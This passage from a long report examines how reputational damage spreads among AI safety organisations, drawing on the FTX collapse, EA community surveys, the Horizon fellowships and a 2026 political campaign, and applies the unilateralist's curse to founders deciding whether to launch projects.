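Research on minorities suggests that strange opinions can spread even when their holders have no credit. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which groups of six, including two actors, looked at blue slides. When the actors called every slide green, the other participants said green 8.42% of the time, compared with 0.25% in groups without actors. When the actors said green only two thirds of the time, the figure was 1.25%. Consistency increased the actors' influence, but the effect was small, and the colour of a slide is much simpler to judge than AI policy.

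Tone also mattered in experiments on social issues such as ecology, where minorities that softened their slogans generally won more open agreement than those that took an absolute line. In some of the studies, rigid minorities did worse when people could attribute their stance to their members' psychological traits. This fits Greenwood's argument that listeners may tolerate a strange idea on its own, but can easily explain it away if the people who hold it also seem strange.

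The number of odd views a speaker can express without losing too many listeners also depends on whether the audience tends to accept or reject those views together. Suppose a speaker with 100 listeners holds three odd views, and each view puts off half of those who hear it. If the views are unrelated, about 12 listeners remain. If the views belong together politically, those who accept the first will tend to accept the others, and close to 50 remain. *The economy of weirdness* argues from this that someone who has already taken one divisive position may lose little by adding more of the same kind. However, the speaker keeps one political side and loses the other, which is a problem for a field that needs support from both parties in a legislature.

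Wildeford accepted a more basic objection from readers of his post, which was that "weird" lumps together people who seem unserious, untrustworthy or unrealistic, when each impression needs a different remedy. A suit may help someone who seems unserious, but it won't make an unrealistic demand more realistic. Another reader said that after she joined EA, Wildeford's idea led her to feel that every odd thing she did made the world worse, which left her less confident and probably less likeable. By 2022 Wildeford thought that people had taken the post more seriously than he wanted, and that EA was credible enough to risk some weirdness.

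What counts as weird also changes. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. Its 2025 statement went much further and asked for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the supporters as a bipartisan coalition. By September 2026 the AI companies were themselves warning of disaster so loudly that Greenwood complained about it. Greenwood's essay suggests that the companies want the power to regulate themselves, with friendly researchers to oversee them, and does not take their warnings as a sign that the researchers had been right. The motives of people who warned of disaster became easier to suspect as the idea became less strange.

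### What can a founder change?

Carelessness is the easiest fault to fix. The Future of Life Institute only needed to wait while someone read the names. Naivety is nearly as easy to reduce, since critics will usually explain what is wrong with a plan if a founder asks them before announcing it. Expertise takes years to acquire, but a founder can limit her claims to what she already knows, as Nonlinear's founders tried to do.

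Independence is harder to achieve than disclosure. Epoch could have removed much of the grievance by telling every contributor that an AI company was paying. It could not have done without the money as easily, because it had approached several potential funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. An organisation that needs a company's money, or access to its models, will attract some suspicion even if it discloses everything.

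A founder can explain herself plainly and answer hostile questions politely. She has less control over her private life, and none over the private lives of other people in the field. She shouldn't have to correct some of the things outsiders find strange, such as an accent or a disability. She can leave cryonics and open borders out of a meeting about AI because they have nothing to do with her work, but she has to discuss the claim that advanced AI might kill a great many people, since that is why her organisation exists.

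## What does the record since FTX show about damage to AI safety?

No studies directly test whether reputational damage spreads between AI safety organisations, so the best available test is what happened after the field's public embarrassments. The largest was the collapse of FTX in November 2022. A year later, journalists reported that a funder linked to EA was paying the salaries of AI advisers in Congress. In 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to a protest group. In 2026, the Trump administration began a campaign against EA.

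Events like these can damage a label (people may stop calling themselves effective altruists), an organisation (it may lose donors or access to officials) or the issue itself (the public may stop believing that advanced AI is dangerous). One kind of damage doesn't have to lead to the others. The EA label has clearly suffered since 2022, and so have some organisations, but public concern about AI was high in late 2026.

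Most of this evidence concerns large actors, such as FTX, which was worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic, a leading AI company. Their troubles are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a blunder by a four-person start-up. Some of the other organisations involved were much smaller, including the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the Washington fellowships, and the protest group Stop AI.

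### What the collapse of FTX cost

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor. His foundation's Future Fund made grants for AI safety, pandemic prevention and other longtermist work, and had committed about $132 million by the end of June 2022. When FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned. Some grantees never received money the fund had promised, and others worried that FTX's creditors would claim back money they had already spent. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, eventually agreed to return about $27 million. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

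Much of this harm came from the loss of FTX's money rather than from damage to reputation. A laboratory waiting for a $1 million grant from the Future Fund would have lost it even if the field's reputation had not suffered. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), which draws partly on the experience of fundraisers for Effective Ventures' projects, calls the end of FTX's own donations "by far the biggest impact" on major giving.

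Other donors' reactions are better evidence of a spillover, and they were mixed. A couple of significant donors became more cautious about funding EA's growth, a few gave more to fill the gap, and most hardly changed. One organisation reported more interest from donors. The compilation includes a guess that fundraising for specific causes barely suffered, while fundraising to build the EA community suffered mildly or moderately. If so, donors distinguished between the movement and the problems it works on. But these are anecdotes from fundraisers, who would not have heard from a donor who quietly lost interest.

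### Trust inside the movement

The best-documented damage was among EA's own members. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people surveyed in December 2022. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to EA, ran the survey with the Centre for Effective Altruism. On a ten-point scale, respondents rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower than they remembered it being before the crisis. About 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public.

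A half-point drop is larger than it may sound, because people who are very unhappy with a movement tend to leave it and stop answering its surveys, so most scores fall in a narrow range. A later analysis of the 951 people who gave both ratings found that 43% were less satisfied than before, 53% felt the same and 4% were more satisfied. Two thirds of the less satisfied group lowered their rating by one point.

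People may have remembered a larger fall than there was, since it is easy during a scandal to think you used to be happier than you were. As a rough check, *EA Survey 2022* reports average satisfaction of 7.26 in 2020 and 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse, a fall of only about 0.3. This comparison is also imperfect, because the most committed members tend to answer early, leaving less committed people in the later group. But Rethink Priorities found that satisfaction fell at every level of commitment.

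The decline also lasted longer than some members expected. One reader of the 2023 compilation guessed that the effect on satisfaction would be negligible within two years, but after the first year it had grown. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) put average satisfaction at 6.77, down from 6.99 shortly after the crisis. In The Nonlinear Library's audio version of the report, 41% of respondents agreed that EA had a leadership vacuum, and 22% disagreed. FTX was probably not the only cause of the decline, because other controversies had followed it.

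In a December 2022 survey of EA members, 58% said the FTX crisis had given them concerns about EA's central organisations, but only 25% had concerns about its principles. Respondents who gave higher priority to longtermist causes, which include AI risk, were less concerned on every question and trusted the central organisations more. The AI safety field may therefore have lost less goodwill among its own supporters than the rest of EA did. Those supporters may also have had more reason to play down the scandal, since FTX had funded so much longtermist work.

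### What outsiders noticed

Surveys of the general public are harder to interpret because people claim to know things they don't. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025, and estimated that 12% would say they had heard of effective altruism. But 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. Only between 1% and 2% of adults seemed to know what effective altruism meant when asked to explain it, about the same share as in Rethink Priorities' survey of 4,890 adults in the summer of 2024.

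FTX does not seem to have made effective altruism (EA) famous. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) compares an earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19% of whom claimed to know of EA, with an October 2023 survey, in which the estimate was about 16%. By 2025, more Americans had heard of FTX (16%) than of Open Philanthropy (4%) or 80,000 Hours (about 1%), but fewer remembered FTX than in 2024.

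Among the few who knew what EA was, 65–70% viewed it favourably in 2025 and 20–28% unfavourably. Those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who hadn't. The scandal may well explain part of this large gap, but people who follow business news closely enough to know about FTX may also have read other criticism of EA, or may be harder to impress.

These ratings also come from only about 56 to 112 people, which is 1% to 2% of the 5,600 surveyed. With so few people, the margin of error on the share with a favourable view is roughly 9 to 12 percentage points either way, so opinion among informed Americans could have fallen by several points without the survey detecting it.

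Students were similarly unaware. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* describes campus interviews from November 2022 to February 2023, in which 233 students had come across EA. Only 13 of them (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it. One reader pointed out that these questions would miss a student who had first heard of EA from a friend and thought less of it after the scandal. Asking whether students had any concerns about EA would have been a better test.

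Neither survey was designed to reach the officials, machine learning researchers and wealthy donors whose opinions matter most to a new AI safety organisation. These groups are a tiny part of the population, and they are more likely than most people to know about both EA and FTX. When a reader asked, one of the compilers knew of no plans to study them. The compilation includes claims that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX, but one compiler suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much their colleagues care about the movement's troubles. It is hard to say who is right without a survey of those colleagues.

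By November 2026 the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was telling reporters that the movement was growing again after several difficult years. His evidence, as eNCA reports it, was attendance at a conference in New York, which would not have included people who had given up on EA.

### The Washington fellowships

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report in the *Fortune* article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Each of the three senators helping Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled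 plans to license AI systems.

The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay such fellows' salaries. Many of *Politico*'s sources still called it a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI and had ties to Anthropic. Critics also feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies sooner. Lazzaro went further, describing the whole effort as covert influence by Silicon Valley, though nobody in her account alleged that a particular fellow had changed a particular bill.

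Horizon had been an independent non-profit for only about a year. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for its first class, but Zwetsloot said the funder had been "really hands-off" from the start. He said Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. Fellows and their host offices decided what to work on. He also said some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies.

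This reply is more convincing about instructions to fellows than about how fellows are selected. A funder that never tells a fellow what to think can still influence policy by paying for people who already share its concerns. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, and some of its fellows have published essays against EA's more apocalyptic claims. But people also decide whether to apply, and a programme backed by Open Philanthropy may appeal most to those who admire Open Philanthropy.

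Horizon's funding drew press attention again in 2025, when the Washington Examiner published *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, had introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. An official at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, repeated the charge of a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that its fellows and donors came from across the political spectrum.

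The criticism does not seem to have badly damaged Horizon, since there is little sign that congressional offices became reluctant to take its fellows. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advertisement for early 2026 that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35, its largest group yet. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) shows that Horizon was recruiting again for 2027.

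These numbers don't include any offices that turned fellows away because of the coverage. Demand for people who understand AI also grew quickly after 2023, so Horizon might have expanded even faster without the criticism. Its main funder had no reason to be put off by a report about its own influence: a foundation run by the same couple as Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. A young organisation that depended on donors outside EA might have suffered more.

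The suspicion spread to at least one other organisation. In March 2024 the consulting firm Gladstone AI published a $250,000 report, commissioned by the State Department, on the dangers of advanced AI. VentureBeat, which had been covering a supposed "web" of effective altruists in Washington's AI security circles, reported that critics attacked the report partly because of who wrote it. One critic pointed out that a co-author had written on LessWrong about the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys everything else to make more. The co-author had called it "a very deep and interesting question". Others made a more relevant objection, to the report's methods.

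Mark Beall, another co-author of Gladstone's report, had left the firm to start a political committee called Americans for AI Safety, which launched on the day the report came out. VentureBeat's reporter found this strange for a report that was supposed to be neutral. Gladstone said the committee was entirely independent and that it had played no part in the timing. It also said it had taken no outside funding. Even if all of that is true, launching the two a few weeks apart would have removed an easy reason to doubt the report.

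### An alleged threat at OpenAI

Stop AI, a small group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, was known for blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices. In November 2025, according to *Wired*, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after receiving information that a man from the group had expressed interest in physically harming employees. He had said on social media that day that he was no longer part of Stop AI. The group said it had expelled him and warned the police, and that it remained committed to non-violence.

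This incident comes closest to the worry about new organisations, because a few people in one young group could have made every critic of AI companies look dangerous. Outsiders could also easily have confused one group with another. An OpenAI employee who spent the afternoon locked in an office might well become less willing to talk to peaceful protesters, or even to researchers who want AI development to slow down.

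It is hard to tell whether this happened on any scale. The attacks on the field ten months later give one weak clue. Opponents who wanted embarrassing material had an obvious reason to use the incident, but the charges journalists quoted from their main memo were about shrimp, foreigners and Bankman-Fried. The opponents had either forgotten Stop AI or thought a fraud and some odd moral views would be more effective. Stop AI's quick public break with the man may also have left them less to use.

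### The campaign of 2026

In September 2026, shortly after AI agents hacked outside companies, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Even Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined them. President Trump rejected the call and, Scribner reports, told the head of the chip company Nvidia that "the robots will not be taking over." That week the Pentagon published its slogan against EA, and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. According to Forlini, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

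A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for Axios and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a political adviser to Trump had written it. The adviser did not work for the White House, although eNCA later called the document a "White House memo". According to the memo, EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families and possible machine minds before Americans. It named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network, though both have distanced themselves from EA.

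The memo also mentioned Bankman-Fried, almost four years after FTX collapsed. Fewer Americans remembered him by then, but opponents could still use the scandal to discredit EA whenever the movement was in the news.

Curi and Caputo report one case in which an organisation seems to have lost access because of an unfavourable impression. Months before the memo, Anthropic staff had asked whether its head, Dario Amodei, could meet Trump. White House officials discouraged the idea, and a senior one told the reporters this was because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. But the official spoke anonymously and after the two sides had fallen out, so the remark may have been an insult rather than the real reason. The White House and its allies also had political objections, as they thought Anthropic employed too many liberals and former Biden officials.

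The administration had reasons to attack that AI safety organisations could not have changed through better manners or more careful launches. It feared that regulation would let China get ahead, and Forlini adds that it worried about a fall in the stock market, which AI companies had helped to push up. EA's members were also convenient opponents. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of them leaned left, and most were young, white and highly educated men.

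Critics outside the administration had interests of their own. One Democratic donor, a technology entrepreneur who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe "is crazy" and dangerous. The donor may have been sincere, but such hostility doesn't prove that AI safety organisations had damaged themselves, because their critics stood to lose a lot from regulation.

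The campaign does show how far outsiders can stretch an association. The memo tied a large AI company to a movement that the company's leaders say they don't belong to. It also attacked that movement for views about animals unrelated to AI, though it did not directly attribute those views to Amodei. In this case the damage may have spread from the large organisation to the small ones. A new research group with three staff and a grant from an EA-linked foundation now has the same opponent as Anthropic, whatever the group itself has done.

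### Did people stop worrying about AI?

Public concern about AI remained widespread during the campaign. In a *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans saw AI as at least a moderate risk to humanity. Forlini cited the poll and suggested that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the attacks began, but the timing doesn't support that conclusion. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September, within days of the Pentagon's post, so most respondents had probably answered before they could hear about the campaign. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) connects the result with warnings from industry figures.

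Polls published later are more useful. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that people in both parties worried about jobs and that eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most respondents wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

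These polls asked different questions, so the higher number at the end of September does not mean that concern rose. Concern might also have been even higher without the campaign. But the polls make it unlikely that a few weeks of attacks on EA had persuaded most Americans that the danger was a hoax. Most Americans had never known what EA was, so attacks on it gave them little reason to change their minds about a technology they used every day.

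The public's worries differ somewhat from those of the AI safety field, though. A computer scientist at Quinnipiac said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humanity. Someone who fears fraud or unemployment may support stricter rules without accepting the argument that led researchers to start AI safety organisations.

Legislators also stayed interested in AI safety. Curi and Caputo describe it as a bipartisan issue, and Common Dreams quotes the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen calling for mandatory safeguards and testing. Banks had earlier worked with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China, while a Horizon fellow worked in his office. Some people told Forlini's outlet that the attacks on EA could split the parties on the issue. In early November it was still too soon to know, and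 a bill might fail simply because the president opposed it.

The EA label may matter more to Republicans than these polls suggest. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities described EA to people who hadn't heard of it, and 67% of Democrats but only 50% of Republicans reacted favourably. Opinion had also fallen most among Republicans since the previous year. A Republican senator whose voters want AI to slow down could support a bill on safety testing and still refuse to meet the EA-funded group that helped to draft it. This wouldn't set back AI safety as an issue, but the group would lose a relationship, and that loss wouldn't show up in a national poll.

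## Why not leave the decision to the founder?

The case for letting a founder weigh the risk to other organisations herself is that most founders care about the rest of the field and usually know their own projects better than anyone else does. The main argument against it comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), and it applies even if every founder is careful and well-meaning.

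### When the most optimistic person decides

Suppose ten people in the field are each considering the same publicity campaign, and any of them could run it without asking the others. The campaign would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Nobody knows this value, so each person estimates it. Their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the true value. Each person goes ahead if her own estimate is above zero.

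Each person has about a 16% chance of making that mistake, because it requires overestimating the campaign's value by more than 1. The field avoids the campaign only if all ten people get it right, and the chance of that is 0.841 to the power of ten, or about 18%. There is therefore about an 82% chance that at least one person goes ahead.

When several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful steps happen too often. This is called the unilateralist's curse. If N people each estimate the value of a step whose true value is V, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N, where F(x) is the probability that the error in a person's estimate is smaller than x. As N grows, this chance approaches certainty.

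The model assumes that people share a goal, that any of them can act whatever the others think, and that the result is the same whoever acts. It also assumes that their estimates can be wrong and that they act on those estimates alone. Nobody has to be selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues give the real example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have done so before him. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

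Needing a partner helps less than one might expect. If the campaign needs two willing people, it still goes ahead 49% of the time, because at least two of the ten are often too optimistic. Needing money may not help much either. If ten funders judged the campaign independently and only one had to say yes, the chance of it going ahead would again be 82%.

The person who goes ahead may be worse at judging and carrying out a project than the model assumes. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, which applies the argument to groups campaigning for AI systems that might have minds, notes that people tend to overrate their own ideas. It adds that those who misjudge whether to start something are also likely to make more mistakes in carrying it out.

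Experiments suggest that people do fall into this trap. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants often took a step that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from taking steps that looked good. They acted alone too often overall, but less often when only a few people could act and those people knew the stakes were high. Many AI safety founders are in roughly that position, so they may be more cautious than the model predicts.

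The unilateralist's curse matters little for many new organisations, because their mistakes would do other people almost no harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that society often has ways to catch errors later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later trials exist to find such problems. Likewise, most new businesses fail, but it is good that people keep starting them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where disasters are rare but extreme, where regulation is weak, and where the technology is new. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

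A safety organisation doesn't necessarily pose the same dangers as the technology it studies. Other researchers can correct a weak technical paper, but there is no later check to catch the mistake if the organisation gives a group of legislators a poor first impression of the whole field.

### How people can lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe several ways to do this.

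The ten people could share what they know. If they averaged their estimates, most of their errors would cancel out, and they would approve the bad campaign less than one time in a thousand. But discussion takes time, and people may not know who else is considering the same idea. People also sometimes still disagree after sharing everything they know.

A founder who can't consult anyone can still imagine being the only one to go ahead. In that case, nine other sensible people would have considered the campaign and decided against it, so she would probably be too optimistic. She should set a higher bar. If all ten people required an estimate above 1 instead of above zero, the bad campaign would go ahead 21% of the time, down from 82%. The field would lose very little, because a good campaign worth +1 would still almost always happen. Each of the ten would have an even chance of estimating its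 value above 1, and only one has to.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, points out that if everyone reasons this way and always holds back, the fact that nobody else has acted is no evidence of what they think. The founder might as well trust her own judgement again. The post's solution is for people to act only some of the time. With fifteen people whose impressions are each right 75% of the time, a person with a favourable impression should go ahead with a probability of about 15%. A harmful step would then happen about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their first impression. This is still a poor result, and few founders will decide at random whether to start an organisation. The post recommends a majority vote if people can hold one.

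People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of letting only the tallest person decide. Even this would cut the risk from 82% to 16%, because the campaign would go ahead only if that one person overrated it, rather than if any of the ten did. With a majority vote, the risk falls to about 0.2%, because at least six of the ten would have to overrate the campaign. If a vote is impractical, a founder can try to imagine how it would go.

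Scientists have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing.

### When anyone can say no

Now suppose the campaign is a good one, with a true value of +1. Each of the ten people has a 16% chance of underestimating it so badly that she thinks it harmful. If any of them can veto it, there is an 82% chance that at least one will block it. This is the bureaucrat's curse, in which the most pessimistic person decides and good steps happen too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues treat it as the same problem in reverse. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

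A founder who drops her plan whenever someone she respects objects has given each of her advisers a veto, even if none of them has formal power. The more people she asks, the more likely she is to abandon a good project. She can largely avoid this by requiring more than one objection before she drops a plan. The ten will block the good campaign about 20% of the time if it takes three of them to stop it, but only about 0.2% of the time if it takes a majority of six.

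The first curse is probably a risk for founders who never ask anyone, and the second for those who ask everyone and try to satisfy them all. Advice to consult more widely may do most harm to the second group, because they are the most likely to follow it.

The second kind of mistake, not running a good campaign, is also harder to notice than running a bad one, which may end up in the newspapers. For example, one of Nonlinear's co-founders dropped a project after being advised against it, and nobody can now check what it would have achieved.

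Economists have studied this trade-off in organisations generally. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and Sah and Stiglitz argue in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) that the way an organisation arranges its decisions affects how those errors combine. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they study how much agreement a committee should require, given both kinds of error and the cost of evaluating projects, and find that the best level depends on the circumstances.

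*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2012) considers a case close to the unilateralist's curse. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet is so cheap that one frightened country could do it for everyone. In Weitzman's model, requiring a supermajority, meaning more than a simple majority of votes, gives the best outcome.

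### When the advisers think alike

All these figures are correct only if the ten people make independent errors. That is unlikely in AI safety, where many people trained in the same programmes, have the same friends and depend on the same funders. If all ten have read the same essays and none has worked in a legislature, they may all overlook the same reason legislators would dislike the campaign.

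The table gives the chance that a given number of the ten people misjudge the campaign, whether it is the bad one or the good one. In the middle column, half of the variance in each person's error comes from a source they all share. In the last column, all ten make exactly the same error.

| People who misjudge the campaign | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 82% | 54% | 16% |
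| At least three | 20% | 24% | 16% |
| At least six | 0.2% | 8% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken both curses, because ten people who think alike are less likely to include a lone optimist or pessimist. But they make a majority vote much less reliable. When the errors are fully shared, asking ten people is no better than asking one, although the founder may feel much more confident after hearing the same answer ten times.

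A founder would therefore learn more from a few people with different backgrounds than from many close colleagues. For a campaign aimed at legislators, she could ask a former legislative aide and someone who thinks the field exaggerates the danger. Each of their estimates might be less accurate than a colleague's, but they are less likely to all be wrong for the same reason.

### How many objections should stop a project?

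80,000 Hours recommends discussing a project with other informed people in the field and trying to reach a shared view of its value. If a significant minority still expects it to do significant harm, the founder should stop. She has much less reason to stop if they just find it unimpressive, especially if they haven't thought about it much, because no project excites everyone.

80,000 Hours doesn't put a number on "significant minority" or "significant harm". Suppose that three of the ten people count as a significant minority and that an estimate below −1 counts as significant harm. If their errors are independent, the bad campaign would go ahead about 5% of the time, and the rule would stop the good one only about 0.1% of the time. This is much better than letting either the most optimistic or the most pessimistic person decide.

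Separating harmful projects from unimpressive ones makes a big difference to how often people object. Suppose a campaign has a true value of zero, meaning it wastes a little effort but hurts nobody. Half of all estimates will be below zero, so if every negative estimate counted as an objection, at least three people would object about 95% of the time. If only estimates below −1 count, the figure is about 20%. Advisers therefore need to say how much harm they expect and why, for example "this will make the ministry stop talking to us" rather than just "I wouldn't fund this".

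The rule has weaknesses too. A mildly harmful campaign, worth −0.5, would still go ahead about 36% of the time, because few people would see it as seriously harmful. If all ten people made the same error, the campaign worth −1 would go ahead 16% of the time instead of 5%.

A majority vote is hard to beat when errors are independent. A simpler version of the minority rule, in which any three negative estimates stop the campaign, would then do better overall only if bad campaigns were about sixteen times as common as good ones. But if half of the variance is shared, it does better once bad campaigns are about twice as common. It then lets through 3% of bad campaigns and blocks 24% of good ones, compared with 11% and 8% for a rule requiring six objections. The case for listening to a minority is therefore stronger in a close-knit field, where a majority may all be making the same mistake.

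### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* opposes the principle of conformity, citing people who did a great deal of good by defying those around them, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It argues that society already punishes dissent in many ways, from imprisonment to withholding promotions, and that another reason to conform would slow progress. It says that where special caution is needed, people should argue about the specific harm they expect.

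Bostrom and colleagues took this objection seriously from the start. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) admitted that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, and called this implication embarrassing. The published version instead discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong.

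People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the more numerous ones who failed. The historical examples also fit the model badly. A commenter on the critical post notes that Galileo and the Church did not share a goal, and that many of Ellsberg's colleagues were involved in what the Pentagon Papers revealed. Schindler and the Nazis did not share a goal either. These cases are weak evidence about a founder whose advisers share her goal, but they do give her a reason to ask whether an adviser has something to lose. For example, the director of a rival organisation may sincerely believe that a new competitor would harm the field, but he would also lose funding to it.

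A better reply is that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset too much deference. Bostrom and colleagues accept that if people are still too deferential, removing the curse alone could make things worse. Whether people in AI safety defer too much is hard to measure. The field has few large funders, which gives people a reason to avoid upsetting them, but it also attracts people willing to hold unpopular opinions.

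I think the objection succeeds against a general rule of conformity but not against the narrower rule from 80,000 Hours. Under that rule, a founder can ignore people who find her idea odd or boring, and has to stop only if several informed people expect serious harm to others.

### What if the founder knows more than her advisers?

A founder may have spent a year on a plan that her advisers consider for half an hour. If she is twice as accurate as they are, with a standard deviation of 0.5, she will misjudge either campaign about 2% of the time. That is worse than a majority vote of ten independent advisers (0.2%), but much better than a majority vote of advisers whose errors are half shared (8%). So a founder who knows more than her advisers can reasonably overrule them if they tend to make the same mistakes.

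But overconfident founders will also believe they are twice as accurate. 80,000 Hours suggests that people should trust their own views more when they have expertise or a good track record, or when they can point to information that others lack. The last is the easiest to check, because a founder who can point to the information can usually share it. If her advisers still expect serious harm after hearing it, her extra knowledge no longer explains the disagreement.

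Sometimes a founder can't share the decision. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of scientists who have discovered how to make HIV spread through the air and are deciding whether to publish. They can't ask the public without giving away the secret, but they could try to imagine what outsiders would want if they knew. A safety organisation that finds a serious flaw in an AI model might face a similar problem, although it could still consult a few people it trusts to keep quiet. Secrecy is seldom a good reason to decide alone about an ordinary campaign or training programme.

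### Can deference hide information?

If people defer to one another, their opinions stop being separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the first adviser wrongly thinks the good campaign is harmful, and the other nine respect her too much to disagree. The founder hears ten objections based on one person's judgement. Such a group would block the good campaign 16% of the time even under a majority rule. A commenter on the critical post gives the example of a religion whose followers all take their opinions from one guru, so his view looks like the consensus although only he has thought about it.

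The commenter adds that agreement means most when it comes from people who usually think differently, and that pressure to conform discourages them from doing so. In any field that tells its members to respect the consensus, people who expect to be overruled may not bother to form an opinion, and those who doubt a popular project may keep quiet.

The usual reply is that a founder can think independently but should go along with others when she acts, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". 80,000 Hours makes a related distinction between a person's own impression and their "all-considered view", which also takes account of what other people think. Advisers help most by giving their own impressions, while the founder should base any high-stakes decision on her all-considered view. If advisers give her their all-considered views instead, she may count the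 same opinion several times.

A founder who consults friends or an advisory board can therefore ask each person for a written estimate and reasons before any of them hears what the others think. They can then meet to discuss their disagreements. If she starts with the meeting, the first confident speaker may influence everyone else, and she won't be able to recover their original opinions.

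## What can an expert advisory board do?

An advisory board is a standing group of outside experts who advise an organisation but have no legal power over it. Having one saves a founder from looking for new advisers every time she has a plan. Its members can spot dangers in a plan before others do. They can also supply knowledge that the staff lack, which is what Nonlinear's founders hoped to get from machine learning experts. Finally, they can introduce the founder to officials and donors, or lend credibility to a little-known organisation.

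An adviser can lend her name by answering one email, but to spot dangers she needs to see the plan and spend hours reading. A founder can therefore gain a reputation for caution without being cautious. Outsiders won't easily notice, because a website's list of professors looks the same whether or not they have read anything.

### Advisers and directors

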